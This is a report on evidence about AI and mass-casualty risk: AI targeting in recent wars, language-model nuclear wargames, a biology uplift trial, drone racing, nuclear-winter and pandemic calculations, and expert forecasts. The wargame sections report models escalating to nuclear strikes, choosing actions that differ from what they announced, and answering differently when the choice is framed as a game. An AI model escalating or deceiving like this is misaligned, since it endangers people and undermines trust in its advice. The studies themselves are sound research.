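Even by the officers' account, people set the score above which a man became a target, decided how long to spend on each name and chose how many civilians could die with him. Lavender supplied far more names than analysts could have found by hand. It probably raised the death toll if the army would otherwise have run out of targets, but had less effect on it if the army would have bombed as heavily with a worse list.

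### The Libya case

Many news reports have described a strike in Libya in 2020 as the first time an autonomous weapon killed someone. Their source is a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts. The panel wrote that drones and other weapons "hunted down" convoys of forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated in March 2020, after an offensive by the government in Tripoli. It named the Turkish-made Kargu-2 as one of these weapons and called it a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data link to its operator.

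The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do and said it was present, but did not state that one killed anyone or chose a target by itself during the retreat. The manufacturer's chief executive later said that the Kargu-2 attacks only when an operator orders it to, though he had an interest in saying so and the company's marketing had advertised autonomous features. An autonomous attack in Libya is possible, but the panel published no video, software log or wreckage that could show whether one happened, and no one can confirm any deaths from one.

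### AI in the wars of 2026

Ukraine is the clearest case of AI in the weapons themselves. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the documented use of AI was in choosing what to bomb. US Central Command said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The *Washington Post* reported that the military's Maven system, which included Anthropic's language model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. In March, Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools to sort through data. He said the tools could do in seconds what had taken hours or days, but that people would always decide what to shoot and when.

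On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. Iranian officials said more than 160 people died, most of them children. According to the *New York Times*, a preliminary US inquiry found American forces were responsible and had relied on outdated information about the building, which stood beside a naval base. The reporting did not establish whether software contributed to the mistake, which an analyst using paper files could also have made. AI might have passed the old record along faster or left less time for someone to notice it, but determining that would require the records of how the school got on the target list.

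### Deaths from a machine's own choice

No investigation has publicly confirmed a case of an AI-enabled weapon selecting the person it killed. The total is higher under wider definitions of autonomous weapons, such as the ICRC's, which includes mines. Mines and explosive remnants of war kill about 2,000 people a year. In 2003, software in American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq mistook two allied aircraft for missiles. The human crews had seconds to catch each error, and the batteries shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen.

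If drones that select their own targets have not yet killed anyone, they probably will, and for practical reasons nobody would know. Monitors classify deaths by weapon, and the UN's figures have a category for short-range drones but none for drones that selected their own target. The same drone can be guided by a pilot or select its own target, and its computer is destroyed when it explodes. The army that launched the drone holds any surviving recording, and may prefer to boast about its technology or deny using it. Even with a recording, many cases would be hard to classify, for instance if a pilot clicked on a truck and the software's tracking drifted to a man running away from it.

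The number of people killed by drones that selected their targets autonomously is unknown, and it could be large without anyone noticing. Suppose drones caused three-quarters of the 110,000 Russian deaths in Syrskyi's figure for 2025. If the drone selected the target autonomously in 1% of those cases, about 800 people would have died this way, and every published death toll would be the same.

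## Experiments on AI in crisis decisions, biology and drone flight

No experiment can measure how many people AI would kill, so researchers test single steps that could lead to deaths. They have examined whether language models, the technology behind chatbots, recommend nuclear strikes in a crisis, whether chatbots help beginners with the laboratory work involved in making a virus, and whether software can outfly a skilled drone pilot. A change at one step may have no effect on the death toll, because deaths also depend on other steps, such as whether a leader follows a model's advice to strike or whether a faster drone finds someone to hit.

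### Language models as national leaders

In 2024, researchers began putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early study in which all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases nuclear.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a longer and more detailed simulation for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match what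 they had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 16 games, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further. The count of 20 may be too high, because Payne's scale ranks a strategic threat above a tactical strike. A model that jumped straight from a nuclear alert to a strategic threat would count as having used nuclear weapons without firing any.

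All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but the game's random accidents, which represent technical failures and miscommunication, escalated it to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

Nuclear moves seldom made an opponent back down. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but that figure also includes nuclear alerts and threats. For moves at the tactical level and above, opponents de-escalated 18% of the time.

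The rules explain some of this aggression. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded while its opponent held firm therefore lost territory automatically. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, makes much the same complaint about the rules. The rules can't fully explain the aggression, though, because GPT-5.2 played under the same ones and mostly held back when there was no deadline, losing all four of those games against other models. When a scenario set a deadline, it reached the tactical level in every game and won six out of eight against the others.

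*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which had no winners or losers, found much less nuclear use. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The models chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. They chose nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

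When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10%). This may not be a bias, since real states differ in how readily they threaten nuclear use.

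By contrast, Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, made launching a nuclear strike the winning move. Each of nine models advised a fictional country on the last turn of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. The prompt stated that the model's leaders expected it to win and that there would be no retaliation. It did not mention civilians. Five models launched in most runs under every condition, and four of those five nearly always did.

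The other models launched less readily, and small changes in wording greatly changed how often they did. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Telling it to write out all its reasoning in English raised the English rate to 93%. The rate was 37% when the same English prompt came with an instruction to reason in Japanese. In Japanese, the model often brought up the moral consequences of a launch, which were not in the prompt.

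GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so its results show how much depends on the set-up.

| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long game without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Long game with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One question with five options | under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | One move in English, where launching wins | 100% of answers |

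Part of the difference comes from how the games were counted. Payne counted a game if a model reached the tactical level even once, and his games averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would choose it at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. That is higher than GPT-5.2's rate without a deadline but far below its rate with one.

### Whether the models are only playing a part

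The blogger stzifkas (2026) objects in *The Models Learned Escalation From Us* that a model in such a game is a trained text system playing a role, not a political leader under pressure. If so, a model may use nuclear weapons in the game because leaders in novels and strategy books do. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, quoted in War on the Rocks, similarly say that training text contains plenty of reasoning about coercion and deterrence and relatively little about backing down.

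Payne has answered a narrower criticism, that his Cold War setting steered the models towards particular moves. He points out that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting, and that each kept its own style whichever country it led. This is a good reply to that criticism, but it doesn't answer the objection about roles, since models can play the same role in different ways.

Some evidence suggests that models are more likely to answer when the decision is presented as a game. Touchent found that several of the nine models he tested, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. He did not measure how often models would launch outside a game, so the finding does not show whether the framing affects what they choose.

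The War on the Rocks article comes closest to a direct test. It describes simulations in which models took opportunities to de-escalate until the researchers changed the game's objectives. The article suggests that objectives drive the escalation more than anything in the models themselves, but it acknowledges that three cases with a few runs each are too few to decide between explanations.

A better test would put people in the same game, because they might also use nuclear weapons readily when the victims are numbers on a screen. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis from 2021 that abstract, computer-assisted wargames encourage escalation because they hide the harm it does to people. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players for comparison. A 2024 study did compare models with national security experts, in a US–China crisis without nuclear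 options. Payne writes that it found the models significantly more aggressive, but in the wording Touchent quotes, their responses only "can be more aggressive".

In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), defence attachés from NATO countries played against an AI opponent in an Arctic crisis scenario, and they and outside specialists judged whether it behaved as Russia plausibly would. The exercise tested how well the model imitated an adversary, but did not test whether it would escalate sooner than a person in the same position.

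There is no good evidence that language models are more willing than people to start a nuclear war, but there is much better evidence that their advice can change with a deadline, a scoring rule or the language they reason in. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but officials may still read a model's analysis before they decide, so these changes could matter in a real crisis. None of these experiments measured whether officials would follow a model's advice.

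### Beginners in a laboratory

Making a biological weapon takes practical laboratory skill, and chatbots might make up for a lack of training. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do a harmful task with AI help.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of how much AI helps people do work in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble stages in making a virus. None of the tasks involved a dangerous virus. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no instruction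 in the tasks.

Four people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 40% to succeed with AI and 19% without. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

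Other results were more favourable to AI. On one task, 69% succeeded with AI help and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling, though they put the probability of some improvement at 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

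If about 7 in 100 beginners succeed without AI, as in the internet group, the model's range for the core sequence implies that between 5 and 16 would succeed with it. An increase to 16 would be serious if many people were trying, but most beginners would still fail.

The participants' reports suggest why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with one's hands. On one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. On the only task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more did no better.

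### Why developers' tests give larger numbers

AI developers have reported larger benefits from AI in written tests. Anthropic's 2025 system card (test report) for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which small groups had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Plans made with the model averaged 63%, compared with 25% for plans made with the internet alone. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help to people with basic technical training.

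The gap probably exists because the two trials measured different things. A grader can give partial credit for a plan, while laboratory work can fail because of a single mistake. Someone who gets eight out of ten steps right on paper might score 80%, but if each step has an 80% chance of working in the laboratory, all ten will work only 11% of the time. A stronger model doesn't explain the gap, because Opus 4 was among the models available in the laboratory trial.

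Developers test models to decide on safeguards before release, so they have reason to look for the most help a model could give a capable user. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, measured how much the models actually helped beginners. A model that is of little use to a student could still be of great use to a trained biologist, who can spot its errors.

Developers' assessments from 2026 cover stronger models than the trial did. Hong and colleagues cite 2026 reports from Anthropic and OpenAI when they warn that tests of knowledge may overstate how much AI helps in a laboratory. They also warn against using their trial to estimate the worst that the newest models could do. Specialised biology models released since the trial make fewer errors on some of the tasks that held the AI group back, and people are becoming more skilled at using AI. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did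 not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, but it can't rule out that later models will.

Even someone who completed every task would have been far from making a weapon. The researchers supplied the materials and a working laboratory, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. An attacker would also need a dangerous pathogen and a way to spread it, and the number of deaths would depend mostly on how it passed from person to person.

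### AI against human pilots

In April 2025 an AI drone beat three human world champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built it at Delft University of Technology. The indoor course was two laps through 11 square gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. The drone steered with one camera and its own motion sensors, did all its computing on board and reached about 100 km/h. An earlier AI drone, Swift, beat champion-level pilots in 2022, but its developers used an external motion-tracking system to train it.

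The Delft drone finished in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 seconds in the semi-final. Its opponents in those races recorded no finishing time. The two human pilots who lost in the semi-finals took 19.14 and 19.71 seconds when they later raced each other. The AI drone won the final, in which neither side recorded a finishing time. It was clearly faster, but it raced each champion only once, so the tournament provides little evidence of how often it would win.

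Other AI teams did much worse, and human pilots knocked out at least two of them in the quarter-finals. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a drone that came third in the time trial for AI teams but passed only 8 of the 22 gates in the event against people.

The Delft drone was also unreliable at high speed. One of its fastest control programs completed five of seven flights, and a slower one completed 88% of its 43 flights. In a separate race between four AI drones, it flew into another team's drone because it could not detect other drones. Its vision system relied on the gates being rectangular, whereas a human pilot can adapt to a new shape without training. *On Your Own* (2025) lists safe racing between several human and AI pilots, and coordination among AI drones, as unsolved problems.

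The best-known air combat trials have similar limits. In 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a contest in which a program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. But the dogfights were simulated, only guns were allowed, and the program received exact information about the other aircraft's position. In 2023 DARPA and the US Air Force flew an AI-controlled jet in dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots sat in the AI-controlled jet, neither aircraft fired a weapon, and the Air Force did not announce who won.

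These contests all left out most of what a weapon has to do. A racing drone flies a known course in a lit hall and looks for gates of a known shape. An attack drone may have to find a hiding soldier in bad weather and tell him apart from a farmer. It also has to carry an explosive and get past nets, gunfire and jamming. Nobody was trying to stop the Delft drone, though it could cope with some loss of vision, since it once finished the course with half of its camera images corrupted.

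A drone that flies faster than a champion pilot may not kill many more people either. Most of the people whom drones hit in Ukraine are on foot or in vehicles, and an ordinary pilot can usually catch them. A crash rate of two in seven wouldn't stop an army from using such a drone, since both sides already lose several drones for each person they hit. Software would make a bigger difference by letting more drones attack at once, because it can be copied, while a person normally flies one drone at a time. The Delft team's flight controller is small enough to run on a cheap chip, although its vision system needed a more powerful computer.

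## Worst-case calculations and expert forecasts

Researchers cannot test the worst that a weapon could do, so they calculate it from a chain of assumptions or ask specialists and skilled forecasters how likely it is. The calculations are most detailed for nuclear war and much cruder for engineered pathogens and drone swarms.

### From warheads to famine

A large nuclear war could kill most of its victims far from any explosion. A warhead that explodes over a city starts fires across many square kilometres, and if these merge, the rising heat pulls in wind from all sides and creates a firestorm. The smoke contains black soot, which rain and snow wash out of the lower atmosphere within about a week. In the stratosphere, above the weather, soot can last for years because there is no rain and sunlight warms the dark particles, lifting them further. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental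 Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, notes that smoke from Australian bushfires rose from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020. Enough soot at that height would dim the sun worldwide, cool the land and ruin harvests in countries that had no part in the war.

In 2022 a team led from Rutgers University extended this calculation to the food supply. The researchers put six amounts of soot into a climate model, fed the resulting weather into models of crops and fisheries, and worked out how many calories each country would have. They assumed that countries would stop exporting food and that each would give as many of its people as possible the 1,911 kilocalories a day needed to survive. They counted everyone else as having starved to death by the end of the second year.

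| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food | Share of the 6.7 billion people in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
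| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. The last is a war between the United States, its allies and Russia that also hits China. Crops would yield about 90% fewer calories three to four years after that war, and famine would kill about 15 people for every one killed directly. Every war in the table except the smallest would kill more than a tenth of humanity, which counts as a catastrophe as defined here.

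The number of famine deaths depends heavily on how people respond. If the world shared its food equally, wasted none of it and ate all the crops that now feed livestock, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The 2.5 billion deaths in that row therefore result from closed borders and livestock feed as well as soot. In the largest war, people could do much less to adapt, and ending household waste would save only about 260 million people. Even then, about 1.4 billion people would have enough to eat, with Australia doing better than most countries, so the calculation does not predict human extinction.

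The assumed number of weapons is also questionable. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 3,900 warheads deployed with the forces of all nuclear-armed states in early 2025, fewer than the 4,400 that land on cities in the last row. India and Pakistan had about 350 warheads between them, fewer than the 500 assumed. The National Academies suggest that future studies model wars of 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, with both military and urban targets. The Academies also assume that each side would hold back about half its stockpile.

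The number of direct deaths depends heavily on which targets are hit. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated in 2019 that a war between NATO and Russia would kill 51 million people directly, with a 90% range of 30 to 75 million. That is a seventh of the Rutgers team's figure, mainly because the estimate covers fewer countries and includes strikes on military sites.

Soot would also damage the ozone layer and let in more ultraviolet light. According to *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), even a war between India and Pakistan that produced five million tonnes of soot would cause thousands of extra deaths this way. That number is smaller than the rounding in the famine estimate for the same war.

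### The dispute over soot

Scientists who disagree about nuclear winter mostly agree about what soot would do in the stratosphere, but not about how much would get there. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) modelled the war in the first row of the table, which involves 100 bombs of 15 kilotons. When they placed five million tonnes of soot at a height of 9 to 13 kilometres, their climate model gave much the same cooling as earlier studies. They also simulated the fires themselves, which produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot. Nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it. None of their simulations led to a nuclear winter.

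Reisner's team works at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Alan Robock of Rutgers had helped produce the earlier estimates. He and his colleagues objected that the simulated city had too little to burn and too much wind, that the simulation was too short, and that it ignored the heat released when water vapour condenses into cloud. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos researchers said that they had now tried a range of fuel loads, that the wind was only 2.4 metres per second, and that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere rises early in a fire. They conceded that no firestorm had formed in their simulation, but argued that one was unlikely among the concrete buildings of Indian and Pakistani cities. They agreed that the effect of moisture needed more research.

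The Los Alamos result is weakest in its treatment of moisture. Condensing vapour can raise a smoke plume by several kilometres, according to plume studies that the National Academies reviewed, and removing moisture from a simulation lowers the plume greatly. This difference can determine whether soot rises above 12 kilometres. But moisture also produces rain that washes soot out, and the National Academies call this removal a major unknown.

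*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes the opposite conclusions of the two sides of the debate to their assumptions about the source of the soot and the kind of fire. There are few historical cases to check either assumption against. The 1943 Hamburg firestorm sent smoke to an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres, which is the height in dispute. Hiroshima also had a firestorm, but the fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter of the area, perhaps because hills shielded part of the city and there was less to burn. Modern cities contain more plastic and more concrete than these cities did, and nobody knows which difference matters more.

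Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons have generally doubted it. He suspects the weapons laboratories of protecting the case for a nuclear first strike, which would make little sense if the attacker's own population starved afterwards. He may be right, but scientists who favour disarmament also have a motive to predict severe cooling. We can't infer how high the smoke would rise from either side's motives, and Ross accepts that the uncertainties are real.

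The National Academies did not settle the matter. Their committee did no modelling of its own, did not connect any of its scenarios to an outcome and, at Congress's request, left out radioactive fallout. It did establish that errors accumulate, since every step from the choice of targets to the price of grain adds its own uncertainty. It recommended that several research groups run the same scenarios through their models and compare the results, as climate scientists have long done. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee also wanted less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

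*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a catastrophic nuclear winter as unlikely even after a full-scale war with today's arsenals. It supports this with a single footnote citing *How bad would nuclear winter caused by a US-Russia nuclear exchange be?* (Rodriguez, 2019). An online abstract of that post gives 13 to 67 million tonnes of smoke and 2.7 to 7.5 billion deaths from famine. These numbers count against the claim unless MacAskill and Moorhouse mean something close to extinction by "catastrophic". However, the abstract is AI-generated and may leave out how likely Rodriguez thought each outcome was. The Los Alamos simulations would have been better support, although they cover only a regional war.

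MacAskill and Moorhouse are more worried about future arsenals. They argue that if AI enormously expanded industry, states could build far more warheads than they have now, and a nuclear winter would become much more likely. The maximum number of nuclear deaths would then rise even if the weapons themselves didn't change.

On current evidence, a major nuclear war would kill tens or hundreds of millions of people directly and might then starve billions. Whether billions would starve depends on how cities burn, which nobody has measured on the scale of a nuclear war.

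### Why spread matters more than the fatality rate

A bomb's death toll is limited by how many people are near it, but a pathogen's has no such limit if each infected person passes it on to more than one other. The basic reproduction number, or *R*, is the average number of people each case infects in a population with no immunity. If *R* is below 1, an outbreak shrinks. For example, if 100 people catch a disease with an *R* of 0.8, they infect 80 others, who infect 64, and so on until about 500 people have had it.

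Above 1, the outbreak grows until too few people are left to infect. In the simplest model, where everyone mixes freely and nobody changes their behaviour, the share of the population *z* that eventually catches the disease satisfies

*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*)

This gives 58% for an *R* of 1.5 and 94% for an *R* of 3. The next table applies the model to three hypothetical diseases in a world of 8.2 billion people.

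| Share of infected people who die | *R* | People infected | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | 500 (from 100 first cases) | 300 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 4.8 billion | 48 million |
| 1% | 3 | 7.7 billion | 77 million |

Making the first disease fatal to everyone who catches it would add only 200 deaths. Real diseases show the same pattern. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, but people hardly ever pass it on, and it kills about 59,000 people a year. COVID-19 killed millions of people, though they were under 1% of those it infected.

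The model leaves out how people change their behavior when they are frightened. Ebola killed about 40% of people with recorded infections in West Africa between 2014 and 2016, and at first each infected person passed it to more than one other on average. Isolation, safer burials and contact tracing ended the epidemic after about 11,300 deaths. A deadly disease with obvious symptoms gives people strong reason to stay apart, which lowers *R*, but a disease that spreads before people feel ill is much harder to stop.

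A disease would need both a high *R* and a high fatality rate to cause a catastrophe. To kill 820 million people, a disease with an *R* of 3 would have to kill about 11% of those it infected, and one with an *R* of 1.5 about 17%, even if nobody tried to avoid infection.

Published estimates for natural pandemics are based on past outbreaks. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018), in *Pandemic risk*, estimated that influenza pandemics would kill an average of 720,000 people a year over the long run. That is almost the same as the yearly toll of homicide and organised violence together, although nearly all the pandemic deaths would come in a few years. Marani and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used four centuries of records and found that the sizes of epidemics are heavy-tailed, like those of wars. They estimated the chance of a pandemic on the scale of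 COVID-19 at about 2% in any year.

There is no comparable record for engineered pathogens, and estimates of the danger vary widely. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the deaths that could result from accidents at laboratories that make influenza viruses more transmissible. They multiplied the rate of past laboratory infections by the chance that one would start a pandemic and by the likely number of deaths. This gave an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does such work. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did this kind of research, replied that with his own laboratory's precautions a pandemic would happen less than once in 33 billion years. He had an interest in a low number, but the two sides also chose different inputs for nearly every step. When such inputs are multiplied together,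 moderate disagreements about each can produce vastly different results.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the strongest claim, that a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth if the world had made no substantial preparations, such as stockpiling protective suits. They imagine a disease that spreads faster than the Black Death and kills nearly everyone infected. The simple model would also predict that most people would die if such a disease existed and people could not avoid it. But MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a worst case without estimating its likelihood. They don't calculate whether anyone could make such a disease, or how far it would spread once people stayed at home.

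### One drone for every person

MacAskill and Moorhouse also make the most striking claim about drone swarms. They write that one deadly, autonomous, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. A footnote gives the arithmetic. A drone the size of a large beetle takes up 16 cubic centimetres, and the hangar measures 76 by 180 by 19 metres, or about 260,000 cubic metres. For today's population,

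8.2 billion × 16 cm³ ≈ 131,000 m³

which would fill about half the hangar. However, the footnote also says that the drone would fit in a box of about 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres, and the volume of such a box is 32 cubic centimetres, not 16. With the correct volume the drones need about 262,000 cubic metres, slightly more than the hangar holds. The slip barely matters to the argument, since two hangars would be nearly as alarming as one.

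MacAskill and Moorhouse infer from the small volume that such an arsenal could "potentially be built quickly and secretively", but storage is the easiest part of building one. The drones also have to be manufactured. The Ukrainian army, which uses drones more heavily than almost any other, launches perhaps 450,000 small ones a month. At that rate, launching 8.2 billion would take about 1,500 years. The smartphone industry makes around 1.2 billion phones a year and would need about seven years to make as many devices. So a large industrial country could conceivably build the arsenal, for $82 billion if each drone cost $10, but it would have trouble hiding an industry of that size.

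Energy limits how far the drones could go. In 2025, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology flew an insect-sized robot weighing less than a gram for about 17 minutes, but it drew its power through a wire. The Black Hornet, a palm-sized reconnaissance drone, carries its own battery and flies for about 25 minutes with a range of roughly two kilometres. If the beetle-sized drones could do as well, someone would still have to bring each one to within two kilometres of its victim. Covering all the land outside Antarctica would take more than ten million release points. Far fewer would be enough to reach most people, because so many live in cities, so a swarm is a more plausible means of mass killing than of extinction.

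The drones would then have to find people, many of whom would be asleep behind closed windows. Unless the attack happened everywhere at once, it would warn people it had not yet reached. Ukraine's figures, if they are right, imply about 13 drones for each Russian soldier killed or wounded. At that rate, 8.2 billion drones would kill or wound about 630 million people, less than a tenth of humanity. Unprepared civilians would be easier targets than soldiers in trenches. But a beetle-sized drone would carry far less explosive than the drones used in Ukraine, and a shut door or fine net would be enough to keep it out.

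MacAskill and Moorhouse anticipate the point about defences. They write that drones may favour the attacker because it is currently much cheaper to build a swarm than to protect against one. A recent simulation gives some idea of when that would be true.

### When a defending swarm fails

In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone swarm attacking a valuable target and a second swarm taking off to stop it. Each drone fires at its nearest enemy, and its chance of a kill falls with distance. The attackers steer around the defenders. The researchers, most of them from the US Naval Postgraduate School, varied the number of drones on each side and their rate of fire and weapon range.

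The result of each battle depended on how the number of defenders compared with the "effective" number of attackers. When the defenders' weapons reach at least about 60% as far as the attackers', this is roughly

effective attackers = attackers × 5e^(−1.8*r*) × *f*^0.6

where *r* is the defenders' range divided by the attackers' range, and *f* is the attackers' rate of fire divided by the defenders'. The defenders need about twice this number to win. Suppose 50 drones attack and both sides have the same weapons. The effective number is about 41, so the defence needs about 83 drones. If the defenders fire twice as fast but reach only two-thirds as far, they need about 99. In this case the range they lose costs them more than the faster fire gains.

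If the defenders' range is shorter still, the formula no longer holds and the defence collapses, whatever the range of the attackers' weapons. The attack becomes as hard to stop as one 10 to 100 times larger would otherwise be, so 50 drones are equivalent to 500 to 5,000. Clark and colleagues think this is probably because the attackers keep a certain distance as they fly past, and defenders who can't shoot that far hardly ever hit anything.

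The sudden drop is worrying for anyone planning a defence, because weapons that fall just short of the critical range would have almost the same specifications as weapons that just exceed it. But a modest improvement in range could also make a hopeless defence work, so the simulation doesn't show that swarms favour the attacker in general. It models drones fighting drones over one target, and Clark and colleagues have not tested it on real aircraft. They warn that the numbers apply only to the scenario they simulated. The simulation includes no human deaths, so it can't be used to estimate them.

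### The 2022 forecasting tournament

These calculations give the size of a disaster but not its probability. The most ambitious attempt to estimate the probability was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the US-based Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 experts, mostly specialists in AI, nuclear war, biology or climate, and 89 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events.

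The participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could change their forecasts at each stage, and they earned money for accurate short-term forecasts and persuasive arguments. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay for it, the organisers also rewarded participants for correctly predicting the other participants' answers.

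The organisers used the same definition of catastrophe as here, and defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The table gives the median estimates for the period up to 2100. The experts' figures for each danger come from specialists in that danger.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
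| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their extinction estimates by their catastrophe estimates implies that roughly one AI catastrophe in five or six would kill nearly everyone, compared with about one nuclear catastrophe in 54. The experts' estimates follow the same pattern. Both groups evidently believed that a nuclear war would end with some people still alive, whereas an AI system might have a reason to keep killing.

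The two groups largely kept their views after months of discussion, which the organisers had hoped would bring them together. In a follow-up, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics study each other's arguments for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 stayed at around 20%, and the sceptics' at around 0.1%. The groups probably still differ by a factor of 200 because they start from different assumptions about how the world works, which more debate won't change.

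### How the forecasts have fared

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the institute has since checked the forecasts that came due. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to win a gold medal in 2035, and the median expert in 2030, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

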